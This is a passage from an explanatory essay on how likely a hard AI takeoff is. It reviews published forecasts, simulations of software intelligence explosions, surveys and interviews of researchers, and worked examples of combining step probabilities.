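Ord thinks METR's measure of task length has the same problem. It covers only certain kinds of computer work, so an AI with an infinite score might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas.

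### A hard takeoff in some fields only

For the same reason, a narrow measure of ability can rise very quickly while a broader one barely changes. If progress is as uneven as Cunningham and colleagues expect, AI could pass beyond the human range within months in mathematics, programming and computer security, but there might be no takeoff for years in fields with slow feedback and no agreed measure of success, such as medicine, diplomacy and management. An average score across all these fields would not show this difference.

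AI research has elements of both groups. If the parts that a program can score matter most, or if AI learns to judge the rest reliably, a takeoff in programming and mathematics could extend to AI research. If the choice of direction matters more and stays hard to score, AI could write code and prove theorems that nobody can follow while people still make the decisions that determine how fast the research advances. METR's interviews at Anthropic fit the second case better for now, since staff mostly used Claude to try many ideas quickly and then chose among the results themselves.

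## How likely do researchers and forecasters think a hard takeoff is?

Few people have published a probability for a hard takeoff in the strict sense. Most forecasts concern related events, such as when AI will do all AI research, whether progress will become several times faster, or how far software would improve once people were no longer involved. The estimates range from under 10 percent to more than half, often because the questions differ.

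### If AI did all the research

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, come closest to estimating the odds of a hard takeoff. They simulate AI progress after full automation, which they define as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation assumes that the company's stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal problems. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would then take less than a year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years of progress would. Both estimates are conditional on full automation happening.

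The results depend mainly on three inputs. The first is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves at the start than it did between 2020 and 2024. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model mostly suggested 10 to 28 times, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious. Weaker AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements before the speed-up starts.

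They adjust the returns to research effort, r, in much the same way as Eth and Davidson. The adjustments first raise an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to about 4, then lower it to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The distance to the ceiling is how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. They then estimate how much better than the brain a learning system could be, given better data and fewer biological constraints. Combining the two, they estimate that software could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They describe much of this as guesswork. In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

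A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall pace, with half of it coming from more compute. Since the chips are fixed, software has to make up for the missing half. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and ten years requires 20 times. We can compare these speeds with the initial speed-ups in the simulations, where each doubling between 2 and 32 is equally likely:

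| Progress | Time taken | Software speed needed | Simulations that start at least that fast | Simulations that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 6 times | 60 percent | 57 percent |
| 10 years | 1 year | 20 times | 17 percent | 18 percent |
| 3 years | 4 months | 18 times | 21 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 years | 4 months | 60 times | none | 12 percent |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, presumably because simulations in which the speed-up fades roughly offset those in which it grows. The 60 percent figure therefore mostly reflects a judgment about the initial speed-up. Three years of progress in one would be an intelligence explosion, but it could happen without the acceleration that defines a hard takeoff.

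Feedback matters much more over four months. No simulation starts at 60 times the old speed, so the 12 percent that reach ten years of progress in four months must all accelerate to get there. These runs are the model's nearest equivalent to a hard takeoff. When every input is set to its median, however, each doubling of software at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and progress starts to slow after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling.

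Adding the time needed to retrain models barely changes these results. In another version, where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent. That version starts earlier, when r is higher and the ceiling is further away. The events in *AI 2027* happen faster than in about 80 percent of the main simulations.

The model also assumes that researchers and chips are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Its probabilities are too high if the two are complements, and too low if chips keep arriving during the explosion, as Davidson and Houlden expect.

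In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only loop could sustain itself at roughly 50 percent. He counted a loop as self-sustaining if software alone could raise effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. His estimate is about whether such a loop is possible, and he did not require the gain to come within weeks or months.

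### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events, about an event milder than a hard takeoff. They asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. That would mean progress three times as fast, whatever the cause.

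The experts' median answer was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The gap nearly closed, to 20.5 and 18 percent, when both groups had to assume that AI could outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters therefore seem to have doubted that AI would become so good at research more than they doubted that faster progress would follow. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

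The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent for each event, while the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

There were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. A constant threefold speed-up is also well short of a hard takeoff. The question is still useful because it has a deadline. The latest period that counts is 2027 and 2028, over which progress would have to average three times its old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the old pace, though measured against a later baseline.

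### What AI researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives reasons rather than probabilities. It draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, and how the risks compared with other risks from AI.

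Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many thought it would make all the other risks worse, because dangerous abilities would arrive sooner and institutions would have less time to adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI.

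These answers are compatible, since a researcher can give an explosion a 10 percent chance and still consider it one of the worst risks. The definition participants heard described AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. It set no time limit, so someone who expected this to take fifteen years could have agreed that it was possible.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed self-improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic warned that people who raise the subject at a university risk looking like crackpots.

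Company staff have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, which is a good reason to take their views seriously. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial interest in high expectations. So the difference between the groups doesn't show which is right.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is also a poor estimate of opinion in the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from an AI safety training program.

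### Forecasts before and after METR's report

Many forecasters predict when AI will take over AI research, which could start a takeoff, rather than how fast the takeoff would be. Hindustan Times reported in June 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement. According to the same article, such a system would probably face speed limits at first, especially from the supply of chips.

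The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts considerably during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50 percent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

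In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the whole team moved this date to 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That comes close to forecasting a hard takeoff, because AI would have to pass both milestones within 14 months.

They reached these dates by several methods. Simple extrapolations of Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's reported productivity and the share of work it has automated mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched their reading of METR's findings, the median date was February 2027. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

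In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. Such an unlikely result could mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is.

Cotra reached an even earlier date by assuming that the acceleration compounds, in which case a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within about a year. Paul Christiano, whose case for a gradual takeoff rests partly on the warning people would get, also became alarmed. Speaking for himself, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls such short timescales an outlier. It reports that even among people who worry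 about extreme risks from AI, most think these are more likely a few years away than a few months.

#### Those who moved less

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. He hardly changed his mind after METR's report, because he thought the companies' earlier statements had already suggested the same thing. He worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a real possibility.

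Other forecasters had also changed their expectations earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised a forecast that AI would progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, and predicted clearly faster progress instead. The change followed the finding that AI could complete far longer programming tasks when the results were easy to check. An earlier prediction had put such tasks at about four times the length of those in METR's tests, but the real figure seemed to be about 20 times.

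Davidson distinguishes between two conclusions in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now thinks full automation will come much sooner than he did before, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. He divides the loop into three links:

- Better AI does more research work. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he believed.
- More research work adds to total research effort, even without more chips. He thinks this link is only slightly stronger, because a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
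- More research effort leads to better AI. He thinks this link is a bit stronger.

He concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way", and he is less confident in one than Lifland and colleagues seem to be. His reasoning also applies to people who doubt that AI caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress became faster without much help from AI, and hiring and experiment compute did not speed up much either, then research effort must be producing better AI more easily than expected, which would strengthen the third link.

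Naam did not change his view, and still trusts the companies' data on real research tasks more than benchmark trends. OpenAI's report, published two weeks after METR's, gave sceptics further support. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found that its models' progress had sped up only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one.

### Why the estimates differ

| Event | Estimate | Whose, and when |
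|---|---|---|
| AI can create its successor unaided by the end of 2028 | 60 percent | Clark, June 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | More likely than not, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50 percent | Zvi, November 2026 |
| Progress three times as fast over two years, before 2029 | 20 percent and 8 percent | Experts and superforecasters, METR, 2025 |
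| A software-only loop can sustain itself | About 50 percent | Greenblatt, early 2025 |
| Ten years of progress in one year, after full automation | About 20 percent | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 |
| Ten years of progress in four months, after full automation | About 10 percent | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 |

Most of these figures concern different events, so one person could accept nearly all of them without contradiction. For example, Clark's 60 percent does not conflict with the 10 percent in the bottom row. Only the two forecasts for 2027 directly disagree, and they are not far apart.

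Some of the remaining disagreement comes from r. Greenblatt's rough calculation shows how easily one assumption can change the answer. He estimated that algorithms were becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while the chips for research grew 4-fold and effective research labour 1.6-fold. He also gave labour a weight of 0.6 in research and chips a weight of 0.4. A reader corrected his original formula, and he accepted the correction. With the number of chips fixed, it gives:

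r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.90

The natural logarithm, ln, turns yearly multiples into growth rates. With r at 0.90, the loop would fade. If algorithms improved 4-fold a year instead, r would be 0.99, almost at the threshold.

This version assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the research that AI can do. But more efficient training also lets a company build more capable AI. Greenblatt later thought it more likely that each doubling of efficiency quadruples the research AI can do. That assumption doubles r to about 1.8, which would make the loop speed up. Davidson and Houlden make a similar adjustment. Nobody has measured this relationship well, so careful forecasters can reach opposite conclusions from the same growth rates.

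Forecasters also disagree about which past trends to extend. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent acceleration at Anthropic, whereas Naam looks at how slowly success on real research tasks has improved. The superforecasters gave extreme events low probabilities because they expected physical obstacles and believed people would intervene. Yudkowsky's warning about past trends applies to all these forecasts, because in a hard takeoff AI systems would do the research instead of people.

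### Multiplying the steps

A hard takeoff requires several things to happen, so it can be fairly unlikely even if each of them is likely. The argument for it has six premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26 percent

If each of the six steps has a 90 percent probability, the combined probability is 53 percent, but it falls to 12 percent if each has a 70 percent probability. People who disagree slightly about each step can therefore disagree widely about the outcome.

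We can combine published forecasts in the same way. Multiplying Clark's 60 percent chance of a system that can build its successor by Davidson and Houlden's probabilities for what follows gives 36 percent for three years of progress in one year, 12 percent for ten years in one year, and about 6 percent for ten years in four months. These results are only illustrations, because the system Clark forecasts might be slow or expensive, while Davidson and Houlden assume a workforce that does 900 times as much research as the people it replaces.

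Multiplying the chances of each step misleads most when the steps have a common cause and the forecaster treats them as independent. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to both automate and accelerate. Each of the six steps has a 95 percent chance in the easy case and a 65 percent chance in the hard case. The average for each step is still 80 percent, but the chance of all six is 74 percent in the easy case and 8 percent in the hard one. The overall chance is therefore 41 percent, whereas treating the steps as independent would give 26 percent.

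METR's report led Davidson to expect full automation sooner and to think an intelligence explosion after it was more likely. If Clark's system arrives by 2028, AI will probably have been speeding up research more than forecasters expected in 2025, and Davidson and Houlden's original figures may then be too low.

A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. If the software loop has a 26 percent chance of causing a hard takeoff, and a loop that includes chip production has a 10 percent chance of causing one when the software loop fails, the total is about 33 percent. Multiplying Davidson and Houlden's results by Greenblatt's 50 percent would count the same doubt twice, because those results already allow for a low r.

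Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Davidson and Houlden assume no pauses for safety. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that governments or companies will step in soon enough to prevent a hard takeoff would lower a 50 percent forecast that assumes no slowdown to 35 percent.
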